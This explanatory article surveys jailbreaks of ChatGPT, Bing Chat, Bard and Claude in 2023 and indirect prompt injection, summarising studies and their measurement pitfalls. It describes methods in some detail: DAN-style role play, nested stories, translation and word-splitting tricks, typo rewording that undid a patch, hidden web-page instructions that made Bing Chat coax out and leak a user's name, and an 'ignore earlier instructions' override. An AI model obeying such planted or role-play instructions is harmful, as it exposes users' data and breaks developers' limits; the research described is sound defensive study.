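# Jailbreaks of deployed chatbots in 2023: the attacks security researchers documented, and whether the problem has grown worse

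## Jailbreaks and the safeguards of early 2023

A jailbreak is an input that gets a chatbot to give a response its developer trained or set it to refuse. Jailbreaks began to circulate on social media soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Over the following year, hobbyists and security researchers got past the refusals of ChatGPT, Bing Chat, Bard and Claude. Some used role play, as in the widely shared DAN prompt, some disguised the request in an unusual encoding, and some used a computer to search for wording that worked.

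Several people who followed these attacks also predicted that new jailbreaks would keep appearing however many the companies patched, that more capable models would offer more openings, and that each success would do more harm once companies connected the models to email, browsers and other tools. Whether they were right depends on what counts as a jailbreak and how one measures success.

### How a chatbot learns to refuse

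A language model is a program that takes a text and computes, for every word or word fragment (a "token") in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The software around the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At zero the software always takes the most probable token, and at higher values it sometimes takes a less probable one. The independent developer Willison (2025) stresses in *Prompt injection*, a series of blog posts begun in 2022, that the model receives everything as one sequence of integers. The company's instructions, the user's question and any text pasted in between are all part of that sequence.

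Developers turn such a program into a chatbot in stages. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) names three objectives that the training of GPT-4 and Claude pursued: language modelling, instruction following and safety. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts its internal numbers, the weights, so that it predicts the next token better. A model at this stage can continue a manual for making explosives as easily as a recipe. But it is a poor assistant, because it may continue a question with another question. Instruction training then adjusts the weights on examples of requests with good answers, until an answer becomes the likely continuation.

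Safety training uses much the same methods for a different purpose. People, or another AI model, compare possible responses to harmful requests, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred response, usually a refusal, more likely. Testers inside and outside the company look for harmful requests that the model still complies with, which is called red teaming, and the developer trains against what they find. By the companies' own accounts, this worked fairly well. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

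None of this installs a rule of the kind a programmer writes, which blocks a request whenever some condition holds. Nor does it reliably delete what the model picked up in pretraining. A refusal is a run of tokens that safety training has made probable after certain inputs, and other continuations keep some probability of their own. (Wei and colleagues trace jailbreaks to two weaknesses in this arrangement, a conflict between the training objectives and gaps in what safety training covers.)

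A later experiment supports the same point without using a jailbreak. For *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmful requests, in their original wording, to Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small model whose weights Meta had published in 2023. They sent each request 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, their software's default. In their main benchmark, which used one answer per request, the undisguised requests had never succeeded against Llama 2. With 100 answers per request, a check that only looked for refusal phrases found at least one answer without them for all 50 requests, and a stricter judge counted half of the requests as answered. Some of those outputs were incoherent or off the subject, and a small open model is a weak stand-in for the ChatGPT of 2023, so the percentages do not carry over. The mechanism, which Nguyen and colleagues call "probabilistic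 suppression rather than robust exclusion", probably does.

### The chatbots and their layers of protection

ChatGPT had little competition for about two months, until Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a chatbot attached to its search engine, in February 2023. OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March and offered it to paying ChatGPT users. In the same month, Google opened Bard to the public and the start-up Anthropic released Claude. On 18 April, Anthropic released Claude v1.3, which it advertised as less susceptible to adversarial attacks. Researchers in mid-2023 treated GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 as the hardest targets.

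Safety training was the innermost protection. The next layer was the developer's instructions, often called the system prompt. The company places this text before the conversation, normally out of the user's sight, to set the chatbot's name, its tone and the subjects it should avoid. The model receives these instructions as tokens in the same sequence as the conversation, so it follows them only as far as it has been trained to.

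An external filter is a separate program that checks the model's input or output and can block either. A user who has talked the model into an answer must still get past the filter, which may not have processed the persuasive part of the conversation. But filters also make mistakes and can block harmless requests.

Finally, a company could close the account of a user who broke its terms. A ban comes after the model has answered, so it does more to limit repeat attempts than to prevent a first success. Developers also acknowledged the jailbreaks in circulation and updated their models against them, as Wei and colleagues note. The same prompt therefore faced different defences in January 2023 and in June, even though the product name was the same.

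### A word from the phone world, and a neighbour it gets confused with

The word "jailbreak" comes from phones. A few days after Apple began selling the iPhone in 2007, developers released the first tool for "jailbreaking" it, which meant using a flaw in the phone's software to remove restrictions Apple had built in. Owners did this mostly to install programs Apple had not approved. For years, Apple fixed these flaws in its updates and other people found new ones.

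Chatbot users borrowed the term "jailbreak" from phone owners, and it fits because both groups were getting around a vendor's limits on a product they used. Unlike a phone jailbreak, which changes the device's software, a chatbot jailbreak leaves the model's weights unchanged. It affects only one conversation, and the same prompt may fail an hour later because the model chooses tokens partly at random.

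Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. Willison, who popularised the term in September 2022, took it from SQL injection, an old attack on websites in which text that a visitor types into a form runs as a database command. By his definition, prompt injection requires an application that joins trusted text from its developer to untrusted text from elsewhere. In his simplest example, the developer of a translation app writes an instruction to translate whatever follows into French. When a user enters an instruction to talk like a pirate as the text to translate, the app talks like a pirate.

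In May 2023, Simon Willison described an assistant with access to its owner's email. A stranger sends a message telling the assistant to find and forward password-reset emails. If the assistant follows these instructions, the owner loses control of his accounts without having typed anything wrong. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker plants the text in an email, web page or document that the model will read.

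| | Who attacks | Who bears the harm | Which rule the attack breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | People whom the answer helps the user to hurt, and the developer's reputation | The developer's limits on what the model may answer |
| Prompt injection by the user | The user of an application | Usually the business behind the application | The application's instructions about its task |
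| Indirect prompt injection | The author of a page, email or document | The user | The user's request, and often the developer's instructions too |

An attack can be both a prompt injection and a jailbreak, as when someone argues a chatbot out of its system prompt to get a forbidden answer. This overlap is one reason writers in 2023 often used the terms interchangeably. Schulhoff (2024), in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, admits that he had always considered jailbreaking a subset of prompt injection until a discussion on X changed his mind. A month later, Willison wrote that the mistake had become so common that he was unsure anyone could still correct it. The security company Pillar Security points out that two standard references also file jailbreaking under prompt injection: the 2025 list of language-model risks from the software-security foundation OWASP and the ATLAS catalogue of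 attacks from the research organisation MITRE.

Willison insists on distinguishing jailbreaks from prompt injections because the stakes differ. In March 2024 he thought the usual result of a jailbreak was an embarrassing screenshot, and he had not heard of a real crime that depended on one. The harm from a prompt injection depends on what the application can reach, and an application that holds private data or can send messages gives the attacker something to steal. An account of the 2023 attacks that treats the two as the same will therefore tend to overstate the harm jailbreaks could do or understate the harm prompt injections could do.

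### What the attacker can reach

Most people who jailbroke chatbots in 2023 had only a chat interface. Wei and colleagues give the attacker in their tests the same access. The attacker can send messages and read the replies, but cannot see the weights or training data, change the system prompt, or rewrite earlier turns of the conversation. Security researchers call this black-box access. It still allows an adaptive attack, in which the attacker chooses each new attempt based on the model's earlier answers. Developers who pay to use the model through a programming interface have somewhat more control, since they can usually write the system prompt and set the temperature.

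Access to a model's weights makes other attacks possible. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model such as Llama 2 can compute how a small change in the prompt would alter the probability of a compliant answer, and can repeat this thousands of times without a company monitoring them. Instead of changing the prompt, they can also retrain the model until it stops refusing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) leaves out attacks that need the weights or a retraining service because these require a different set-up.

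An attacker can develop a prompt on a model whose weights they have and then paste it into another company's chatbot. Researchers call this transfer when it works. Because of transfer, keeping a chatbot's weights secret does not fully protect it from methods that require weights.

### Attack success rate

Researchers usually report an attack's strength as its attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests that get an on-topic answer under that attack, as judged by a stated method. Wei and colleagues classify each outcome as a refusal, an on-topic response, or unclear (for instance, because the model misunderstood the altered request), and count only on-topic responses as successes. They do not grade whether the answers are correct, although they remark that the answers often looked informative and accurate.

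In a hypothetical test, a researcher puts each of 40 forbidden questions inside the same jailbreak and submits it five times, which produces 200 answers. If 30 of those answers give what the question asked for, the success rate per answer is 15%. But a person who wants the information needs only one good answer, so the researcher may prefer to count a question as a success if any of its five tries worked. If the 30 successes fall on 22 different questions, the success rate per question is 22 out of 40, or 55%.

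The size of the change depends on how the successes are spread across questions. If six questions had succeeded on all five tries and the other 34 on none, both ways of counting would give 15%. If 30 questions had succeeded once each, the second way would give 75%. When every try has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, which is about 56% for *p* = 0.15 and *K* = 5. Nguyen and colleagues give the more extreme example of an attack that works on 1% of tries and has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 tries. The formula may not fit an adaptive attack, where each try builds on the last, or a set of requests that differ in difficulty.

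Published comparisons have gone wrong on this point. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine a study by Huang and colleagues, who reported success rates of 89% for their own method against Llama 2 and 31% for an established rival. Huang and colleagues drew 392 answers per request with their method and picked the most promising one for judging, but drew only one with the rival. Over 392 tries, even a 1% chance of success per try becomes a 98% chance of at least one success, so the gap may be weak evidence of which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 undisguised requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model 50 times each at a very high temperature, and 83% of them succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study of the same requests had scored 88%, though with a different judge.

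An attack's measured success rate depends on the judge about as much as on the number of tries. Reading thousands of answers is slow, so researchers often use a program to judge them. The crudest programs search for refusal phrases and count every answer without one as a success. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack on three open models that translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when judged by phrase search, but 2.7% when judged by a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. When they read 50 final answers from one of the models, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Researchers can't solve this by choosing the stricter program, because which one is stricter can depend on the attack. A trained classifier rated the translation attack far higher than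 the language model did, but gave another attack zero where the language model gave it 37.3%.

Even a fairly accurate judge can make two equally vulnerable chatbots appear to differ. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be α times the share of real successes that the judge catches, plus (1 − α) times the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the true rate is 50% for both systems and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. The judge's errors on the first system are more often failures counted as successes, while its errors on the second are more often missed successes.

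The earlier study with the 17 jailbreaks reported success rates above 80% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests about political activities, a use that OpenAI's rules restricted. Chouldechova and colleagues also read the ten requests in that category and found one whose answer would clearly have broken the rules. They judged seven borderline, and the other two asked for nothing OpenAI prohibited.

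## Prompts written and shared by users, December 2022 to December 2023

The first ChatGPT jailbreaks relied on simple fictional framing. In *A new AI game*, published on 4 December 2022, less than a week after the launch, Willison (2022) described a game he had been playing against the chatbot. The player first asks ChatGPT directly for ideas for crimes, gets a refusal, and then has to talk it into producing a list. Starting with a direct request makes the game harder because the refusal stays in the conversation and influences what the model writes next. Willison suggested getting past the refusal by asking what evil characters in a novel might do, or what a truly good person would do in a world of opposites. He suspected that OpenAI could not fix this.

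### DAN and its successors

The best known of these pretences, DAN ("Do Anything Now"), also dates from December 2022. The prompt asks ChatGPT to play a second AI that has no rules, and to stay in that role. Its author, whom Business Insider calls Walker, spent about an hour and a half testing the wording. Some users felt that ChatGPT's restrictions also blocked content that should have been allowed. Dozens of Reddit users were soon building their own versions of DAN.

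Users rewrote the DAN prompt as earlier versions stopped working. Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of internet culture, dates DAN 3.0 to 9 January 2023 and DAN 5.0 to 4 February. Version 5.0 added a penalty system in which ChatGPT started with 35 "tokens" (points in a game), lost four for each answer out of character, and was told that its character would die when none were left. Users had reached version 6.0 by 7 February, according to Kotaku.

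Vice described the result as "something like an arms race". Its reporters could still get ChatGPT to play DAN, but when they asked for the worst word DAN knew, ChatGPT stayed in the role and declined to answer. A screenshot of a chatbot calling itself DAN is therefore weak evidence that it would answer requests it normally refuses.

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) later tested four DAN versions in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, combining each with 40 forbidden questions and sending every combination five times. DAN 5.0 succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts, DAN 7.0 in 196, DAN 8.6 in 197 and DAN 9.0, which they date to 6 March, in all 200. They tested all four versions in the spring, and they attribute DAN 5.0's low score to OpenAI having begun to block it. The figures therefore show which versions still worked by then, and are weak evidence of how well DAN 5.0 worked when it first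 appeared or how quickly prompt writing improved. Fifty of each version's 200 attempts used questions about political campaigning and government decisions, which OpenAI's policy restricted but ChatGPT always answered. On the other 150, DAN 5.0 got 43 answers, or 29%.

The version numbers also make the series look more inventive than it was. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected 448 jailbreaks for *Don't Listen To Me* and noticed that many DAN variants differed only in the name of the imaginary AI and worked about equally well.

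### Jailbreak Chat and the arrival of GPT-4

Early in 2023 Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, set up a website called Jailbreak Chat to share prompts he had written or collected from Reddit and other forums. Visitors could copy a prompt, submit another, and vote each one up or down by how well it worked, as Metz (2023) reported in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*. Albert justified publishing them by arguing that a thousand people writing jailbreaks would find far more new methods than ten researchers in a laboratory, and that it was better to find them now than in five years.

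OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reposted one of Albert's posts about jailbreaks and wrote that the company was considering paying people who reported weak spots. A spokesperson told Metz that OpenAI encouraged people to push the limits of its models but would warn or suspend users who kept sending prompts that broke its policies, and might ban them.

In an interview for VentureBeat's *Hacker demonstrates security flaws in GPT-4 just one day after launch*, Albert said that fewer than 10% of the jailbreaks he had catalogued for older models worked on GPT-4, which was released in March. He devised one that did in about a day, with help from an idea by Vaibhav Kumar, a fellow student. He said the hard part was making it work for all kinds of questions instead of just one.

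The prompts that worked on GPT-4 were more elaborate. With GPT-3.5, a user could simply tell ChatGPT to answer as a certain character. "With GPT-4, that doesn't work so well", Albert says in Freethink's *How ChatGPT “jailbreakers” are turning off the AI’s safety switch*. One replacement, which he adapted from a blog, nests several stories. It casts GPT-4 as a program that writes about an author who invents a computer with no morals. In the author's story, a village elder asks that computer questions. The user's question goes in at the innermost level, so the forbidden answer appears as a line of dialogue.

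Another prompt told the model to act as a translator, for example from Greek into English, so that it would produce the forbidden text as a translation. Albert told Metz that a Jailbreak Chat user had sent him details of this prompt, which could get GPT-4 to give detailed instructions for making a Molotov cocktail. Albert also had some success splitting a forbidden request into pieces that each looked innocent.

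Albert told VentureBeat that OpenAI was usually slow to patch individual jailbreaks, and that most stopped working together, when the company trained the model further or replaced it. He said he kept writing new ones because there were more "waiting to be discovered". Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, likewise expected "sort of a race", in which updates would disable some jailbreaks and users would find others. People who wrote jailbreaks believed from experience that the problem would persist, before anyone had measured much.

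According to Freethink, Albert and Kumar reported their jailbreaks to OpenAI first and published them only after weeks without a reply. They almost certainly didn't wait that long every time, because Albert posted his first GPT-4 jailbreak within days of the model's release.

### A "universal" jailbreak on four chatbots

Nearly all of these prompts targeted ChatGPT. On 13 April 2023, Adversa AI, which sells security testing for AI systems, published *Universal LLM Jailbreak*, a blog post about one prompt it had tried on GPT-4, Bard, Claude and Bing Chat.

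Adversa built the prompt in three steps. It started with a familiar device, a conversation between two characters with opposite inclinations, whose combined lines make up the answer. This worked fairly well, but filters sometimes blocked the request because of a suspicious word. Adversa then borrowed a trick that programmers had once used against content filters. It split the forbidden topic into two words, each harmless alone, assigned one to each character, and had the characters take turns saying one word at a time. The resulting dialogues tended to wander off the subject, so the last version presented the exchange as a game and specified what the finished story had to explain.

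The main test question was how to start a car without its key. GPT-4, Bard and Claude all answered it with the jailbreak prompt unchanged. Adversa had earlier tried many other prompts on Claude that easily worked on ChatGPT, but all of them had failed. Bing Chat needed a follow-up request for more detail, but it also explained how to start the car when Adversa asked directly, so that result doesn't show whether the jailbreak worked. Adversa therefore tried a question about making illegal drugs, which Bing refused when asked directly but answered when the question was placed inside the jailbreak prompt.

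The demonstration covers two topics, and only Bing was given both. *Universal LLM Jailbreak* reports neither the number of attempts nor any failures, so its success rate can't be calculated. The word "universal" greatly overstates the evidence. Adversa itself calls the jailbreak "not perfect". It also predicts that criminals will use such tricks once businesses deploy these models widely, and ends the post by offering its services. Still, a single prompt written by hand produced forbidden answers from the chatbots of four competing companies, and Adversa didn't need access to any model's weights.

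### Who wrote the prompts and where they shared them

The largest record of these prompts comes from *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, the chat platform Discord and three prompt-sharing websites, and in two open datasets. Of these, 1,405, or about 9%, were jailbreaks. The researchers identified them mostly from labels that users had attached. Three people then checked a random sample of 400 prompts by hand and agreed with one another almost perfectly.

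These prompts came from 803 accounts, 632 of which posted a jailbreak only once. Another 28 accounts kept refining and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. The most productive account, on Discord, posted 36 over 250 days and quickly moved from targeting GPT-3.5 to targeting GPT-4 and Bard.

Yu and colleagues recruited 92 people through social media and personal contacts, selected them to vary in their knowledge of jailbreaking, and asked them to write their own jailbreak prompts. Participants often succeeded whether or not they knew much about language models, and some found approaches that were not in the researchers' collection.

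Until August 2023, most of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues found each month came from Reddit and Discord. From September, about three quarters came from websites. Jailbreak Chat did not contribute to this increase, since it had stopped updating after May. Much of the sharing moved to FlowGPT, where users could publish prompts of every kind and tag some as jailbreaks. Almost 90% of the jailbreaks there targeted GPT-3.5, and fewer than 3% targeted GPT-4.

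Shen and colleagues grouped the prompts by similarity of wording to see how they descended from one another, and got 131 families. Most families had fewer than nine prompts. These lasted 42 days on average and involved about two accounts, while the larger ones averaged 208 days and 24 accounts. The oldest of the large families consists of the original DAN and its close variants. It runs from January to October 2023 in this data, and the researchers suspect that repeated patches ended it. In a later family, users told ChatGPT that its developers had switched on a special mode, and combined this claim with several other tricks. These prompts averaged 934 tokens, against 426 for the DAN family.

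### What the prompts had in common

Liu and colleagues classified the 78 jailbreak prompts they had collected from Jailbreak Chat by 27 April 2023. Three of the researchers sorted the prompts separately, compared results and revised the categories until they agreed. They identified ten patterns, which they grouped into three types.

| Type | What the prompt changes | Patterns | Share of the 78 prompts |
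|---|---|---|---|
| Pretending | The setting. The user still asks the forbidden question, but inside a game or scene | Playing a character, taking on a responsibility, conducting a research experiment | 97.44% |
| Attention shifting | The setting and the task. The forbidden answer comes out as a by-product of other work | Continuing a text, logical reasoning, running a program, translating | 6.41% |
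| Privilege escalation | The model's supposed permissions. The prompt claims that the restrictions no longer apply | Imitating a superior model, "sudo" mode (after the command that gives administrator rights on many computers), simulating a jailbreak | 17.96% |

The shares add up to almost 122% because one prompt can belong to several types. For example, a prompt counts as both pretending and privilege escalation if it has ChatGPT play a character and also declares that an unrestricted mode is on. More than three quarters of the prompts used only pretending, and only two didn't use it at all. One of those two was a request to guess the output of an imaginary computer program with the forbidden question as its input, and the other was just an instruction to simulate a developer mode.

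Liu and colleagues say pretending is popular because anyone can invent a scene, while a translation trick requires two languages. They also rank the patterns by success rate, from 69.0% for running a program to 93.5% for simulating a jailbreak. The ranking deserves little weight because, judging by the numbers of attempts, the results for the top and bottom patterns rest on two prompts each, compared with 70 for playing a character.

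Yu and colleagues sorted their 448 prompts into five categories. The largest, with 218 prompts, asked the chatbot to imitate another AI or an altered version of itself. This category and the 37 prompts that combined several strategies worked best. Longer prompts tended to work better in their data, though the relation was weak but statistically significant. Shen and colleagues found a weak relation in the same direction, but with 55 prompts they could not rule out chance.

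Yu and colleagues also took one very successful prompt and removed its parts one at a time. In the prompt, the chatbot plays an unscrupulous adviser who answers questions from Niccolò Machiavelli. Renaming the adviser made little difference, and replacing Machiavelli's name with an ordinary one lowered success only slightly. Deleting either the statements about the adviser's immorality or the insistence that he never refuses cut success by almost half. This is some evidence that the repetition hobbyists used by intuition, though it reads like bad writing, helped their prompts work.

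### How often the prompts worked

Liu and colleagues wrote 40 questions, five for each of eight uses that OpenAI prohibited. They put each question into each of the 78 prompts and sent every combination five times to each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The 31,200 queries cost $402.21. The researchers judged the answers by hand.

The prompts succeeded in 87.2% of attempts on GPT-3.5 and 74.6% on GPT-4. (One passage in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* gives 87.20% as the GPT-4 rate, but the counts in its tables show that this is the GPT-3.5 rate.) Both rates include the questions on political campaigning and government decisions that neither model ever refused. Without these, the rates are 82.9% and 66.1%. Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4 the questions without a jailbreak, which gives the fairest measure of what the jailbreaks added. On the six subjects where GPT-4 did refuse, it answered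 8 of 150 questions, or about 5%, without a jailbreak, compared with 66% with one.

GPT-4 improved most on content that promotes hate, violence or self-harm, where the success rate fell from 73% to 45%. The rate fell from 79% to 66% for unlicensed legal, financial and medical advice.

In a larger test, Shen and colleagues combined 55 prompts, five from each of the 11 largest families, with 390 questions that GPT-4 had written about 13 prohibited subjects. They submitted each combination five times, for a total of 107,250 queries per model. They counted an answer as a success only if it did what the question asked, so a general description of a harmful tool did not count when the question asked for instructions.

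On average, the prompts succeeded 68.5% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The best prompt for each model succeeded nearly 100% of the time. Five prompts exceeded 95% on both models, and the oldest of these had been online for more than 240 days. Shen and colleagues tested it on versions from March 2023 that OpenAI had kept available to developers, so it may not have worked on the public ChatGPT for that whole period.

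Here too the averages depend heavily on the subject. Without a jailbreak, GPT-3.5 answered 41% of all the questions and 97% of those on political lobbying. The average jailbreak lowered the lobbying figure to 90%, because some prompts gave the chatbot a persona that refused dull tasks such as writing campaign emails. The questions on illegal activity show the effect of jailbreaks more clearly. GPT-3.5 answered 5% of them without a jailbreak, 52% with an average jailbreak and all of them with the best one.

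Albert had said that fewer than 10% of old jailbreaks worked on GPT-4, which is hard to reconcile with success rates of 66% and 68.5%. Part of the gap may exist because both studies could include prompts that people wrote for GPT-4 after its release. Another possible reason is that OpenAI protected the public ChatGPT more heavily than the models it offered to developers. Albert also gave his figure in passing, without saying how he had tested. Yu and colleagues got much lower rates than the other two studies, between 20% and 29% for their five categories across GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, even though they counted any answer other than a refusal as a success. Their questions all deliberately violated OpenAI's policies and included no requests for legal or financial advice, which would have raised the average.

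The studies also disagree about whether GPT-4 was harder to jailbreak. Liu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues found that it was, while the averages of Shen and colleagues show no difference. Much of the disagreement comes from the subjects of the requests. In the data of Shen and colleagues, jailbreaks worked less often on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5 for hate speech, malware and physical harm, but more often for legal, financial and health advice. None of these results supports the capability claim, the forecast that more capable models will offer more openings. They do not refute it either, because GPT-4 also had more safety training, and these tests cannot separate the effect of that training from the effect of greater capability.

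Shen and colleagues tested three external filters on the March version of GPT-3.5. OpenAI's moderation service, which checks the model's answer, lowered the average success rate by 9.1 percentage points. A filter from the company Together lowered it by 3.0 points, and one from Nvidia, which used the same version of GPT-3.5 to judge incoming questions, lowered it by 1.9. Against the single most effective prompt, OpenAI's filter cut the success rate from 99.4% to 56.3%, while the other two lowered it by about 3 points or less. The researchers suspect that such classifiers detect only what resembles their training data. In one example, the chatbot advised a user on what kinds of slur to write, but its answer contained no explicit hate speech.

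### The patch of November 2023

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-3.5 on 6 November 2023, and Shen and colleagues repeated their test on it. They also tested 129 prompts from the smaller families.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | 55 widely shared prompts: average | Best of the 55 | 129 lesser-known prompts: average | Best of the 129 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
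| 13 June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| 6 November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The June update had changed almost nothing, but in November 39 of the 55 widely shared prompts (70.9%) fell below 10% success, including some that had worked nearly every time. A question inside a well-known jailbreak was now much less likely to get an answer than the same question on its own.

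The model answered questions asked without a jailbreak prompt as readily as before, so OpenAI had apparently not made it stricter about the subjects themselves. When the researchers put a harmless question such as 1 + 1 inside the jailbreak prompts that had stopped working, the model refused that too, because it was reacting to the prompt around the question. Shen and colleagues infer that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak prompts, though they could not look inside the system to confirm it.

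If a defence reacts to a prompt's wording, attackers can try rewording the prompt. The researchers used a program to put random typing errors into the prompts. The best prompt's success rate rose from 47.7% to 51.7% with errors in 1% of the words, to 77.8% with errors in 5%, and to 85.7% with errors in 10%. Machine translation into Chinese and back raised it to 60.0%, and paraphrasing by an earlier version of GPT-3.5 raised it to about 70%. An attacker needed fewer than ten altered versions, on average, to find one that beat the original. Some of these gains come from trying several versions, so the rise to 51.7% may be mostly luck, but the larger rises are unlikely to be.

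Typing errors only partly restored the other prompts. They raised the average from 10.3% to 26.9%, 38.8% and 27.9% at the three levels, so at the highest level the errors may have begun to damage the prompts more than they disguised them. All three averages were far below June's 67.1%. OpenAI's patch had disabled most public jailbreaks and made many of them hard to revive, but anyone who started from the strongest prompt could undo most of the patch's effect with a few spelling mistakes.

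Three of the 129 lesser-known prompts still succeeded more than 80% of the time on the November version. One came from FlowGPT and two from Discord, where some users asked others not to post their prompts on public sites, to avoid detection. One family of prompts that began on Discord took 109 days to reach prompt-sharing websites and 142 to reach Reddit.

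## Attacks through web pages, tools and stored data in 2023

A shared jailbreak prompt needs a user who wants the forbidden answer. In 2023, companies connected their chatbots to new sources of text, which let attackers target users who had asked for nothing unusual. The original ChatGPT worked only from its weights and what the user typed. Bing Chat, which Microsoft launched in February, searched the web and wrote its answers from the pages it found. In March, OpenAI announced plugins, which let ChatGPT call outside programs to look things up, search a user's documents or make a booking. That month, Microsoft also announced an assistant for its office software, including email.

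With these connections, the model's input included text that neither the developer nor the user had written. The model's output could also trigger actions, because the software around the model checked for text in an agreed format, such as a search query or a message to send, and acted on it.

### How an indirect prompt injection works

In Microsoft's Edge browser, users could open Bing Chat in a sidebar and ask it about the page they were viewing. An attack by this route has five steps:

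1. The attacker writes an instruction into a web page and hides it from human visitors, for example in a comment in the page's code, which browsers do not display.
2. A user opens the page and asks the chatbot an ordinary question, such as what the article is about.
3. The software copies the text of the page, including the hidden instruction, into the same token sequence as the company's instructions and the user's question.
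4. The model continues that sequence. If the planted instruction has enough influence on the continuation, the model carries it out, either in its answer or by calling a tool.
5. The user receives a false summary or a dangerous link, or loses private data, and sees nothing on the page that would explain it.

The attacker doesn't have to contact the chatbot or know who the user is. The same method works with emails, documents and comments in code that a programmer downloads.

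Mark Riedl, the Georgia Tech professor, tried something similar on Bing Chat with harmless content. Metz reported that he added invented details to his own web page in white text, which a program can read but visitors can't see against the background. The details included a list of "notable friends" that named Roko's Basilisk, an evil AI from a thought experiment. A day or two later, Bing Chat listed Roko as one of Riedl's friends in an answer to him. Riedl had first seen the tactic used by Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton professor, and it resembles an old trick for manipulating search engines.

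According to Metz, Riedl planted a false statement rather than an instruction, so the trick didn't depend on Bing Chat following instructions. It showed that invisible text on a public page could show up in Bing's answers. A separate test was needed to find out whether the model would also follow instructions in such text.

### Tests on Bing Chat and on mock applications

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* and sorted the possible harms into six kinds. They first posted the paper in February. A revised version, written after the release of GPT-4, reports tests on Bing Chat and on chat applications they built themselves.

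The mock applications ran on OpenAI's models and had tools for searching, opening web addresses, reading and sending email, looking up contacts and storing notes. All the tools returned content the researchers had prepared, and none could reach a real system. To test Bing Chat, the researchers hid instructions in web pages on their own computer and opened them with the Edge sidebar, so that no other user would come across them.

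| Kind of harm | Shown on Bing Chat | Shown only on mock applications |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Drawing out the user's real name and putting it into a link to the attacker's site | |
| Fraud | Announcing a fake gift card to get the user's login details | |
| Malware | Recommending links that could lead to malicious software | An email that makes the assistant forward it to the user's contacts |
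| Intrusion | | Fetching new orders from the attacker's server; storing the injection in memory so that it returns in a later session |
| Manipulated content | False summaries, politically slanted answers, suppressing a newspaper, denying that Einstein won a Nobel Prize | |
| Loss of service | Endless background tasks that cause time-outs, corrupted search queries | |

In one Bing Chat test, a researcher played a journalist who asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about his plans, his work and whether he wrote under his real name. Once it had a name, it offered him a link to a supposedly exclusive community, whose address contained the name in scrambled form. Clicking the link would have sent his name to the attacker. The hidden instruction set the goal and told Bing Chat to be persuasive without raising suspicion, but did not specify any topics or techniques.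 The model produced those itself, which suggests that a more capable model might also be more useful to an attacker.

The researchers also noticed that Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak prompt, but followed the same kind of text when it came from a web page. Microsoft apparently filtered users' prompts and the model's answers, but not the web pages the model read.

The researchers tested one other product, GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. An instruction hidden in a software package could influence Copilot's suggestions, but the effect was much weaker in larger programs. They didn't test ChatGPT's plugins or Microsoft's office assistant because they had no access to them.

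Greshake and colleagues report examples but no success rates. They write that their injections often worked on the first attempt, and they left spelling mistakes in them to show how little care the attack required. The examples are good evidence that Bing Chat could follow planted instructions, but they give little indication of how often ordinary users would have been fooled. Some of the chatbot's attempts at persuasion were blatant. The tests also didn't include getting a malicious page into Bing's search results, although Riedl's experiment suggests that this was feasible. The researchers reported their findings to OpenAI and Microsoft before publishing them.

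### No reliable mark between instructions and data

Unlike a jailbreak, an indirect prompt injection may be a request for something the model is allowed to do. An email assistant should forward a message when its owner asks, but the same request is an attack when it comes in a stranger's email. Training the model to refuse harmful requests therefore does not solve the problem.

To prevent the attack, the model would have to distinguish the instructions it should follow from the other text in its input. Developers put markers between the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's answers, but these markers are also tokens, so they constrain the model no more reliably than the system prompt does. Text from a web page can also look just like a user's request. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database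 never runs the text as a command. Language models had no equivalent in 2023, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote that August that the weakness might be inherent in the technology.

The same weakness let users override a developer's instructions directly. In February 2023, a Stanford student told Bing Chat to ignore its earlier instructions and got it to reveal its internal guidelines and its codename, Sydney. Microsoft acknowledged the problem and said it was still adjusting its controls.

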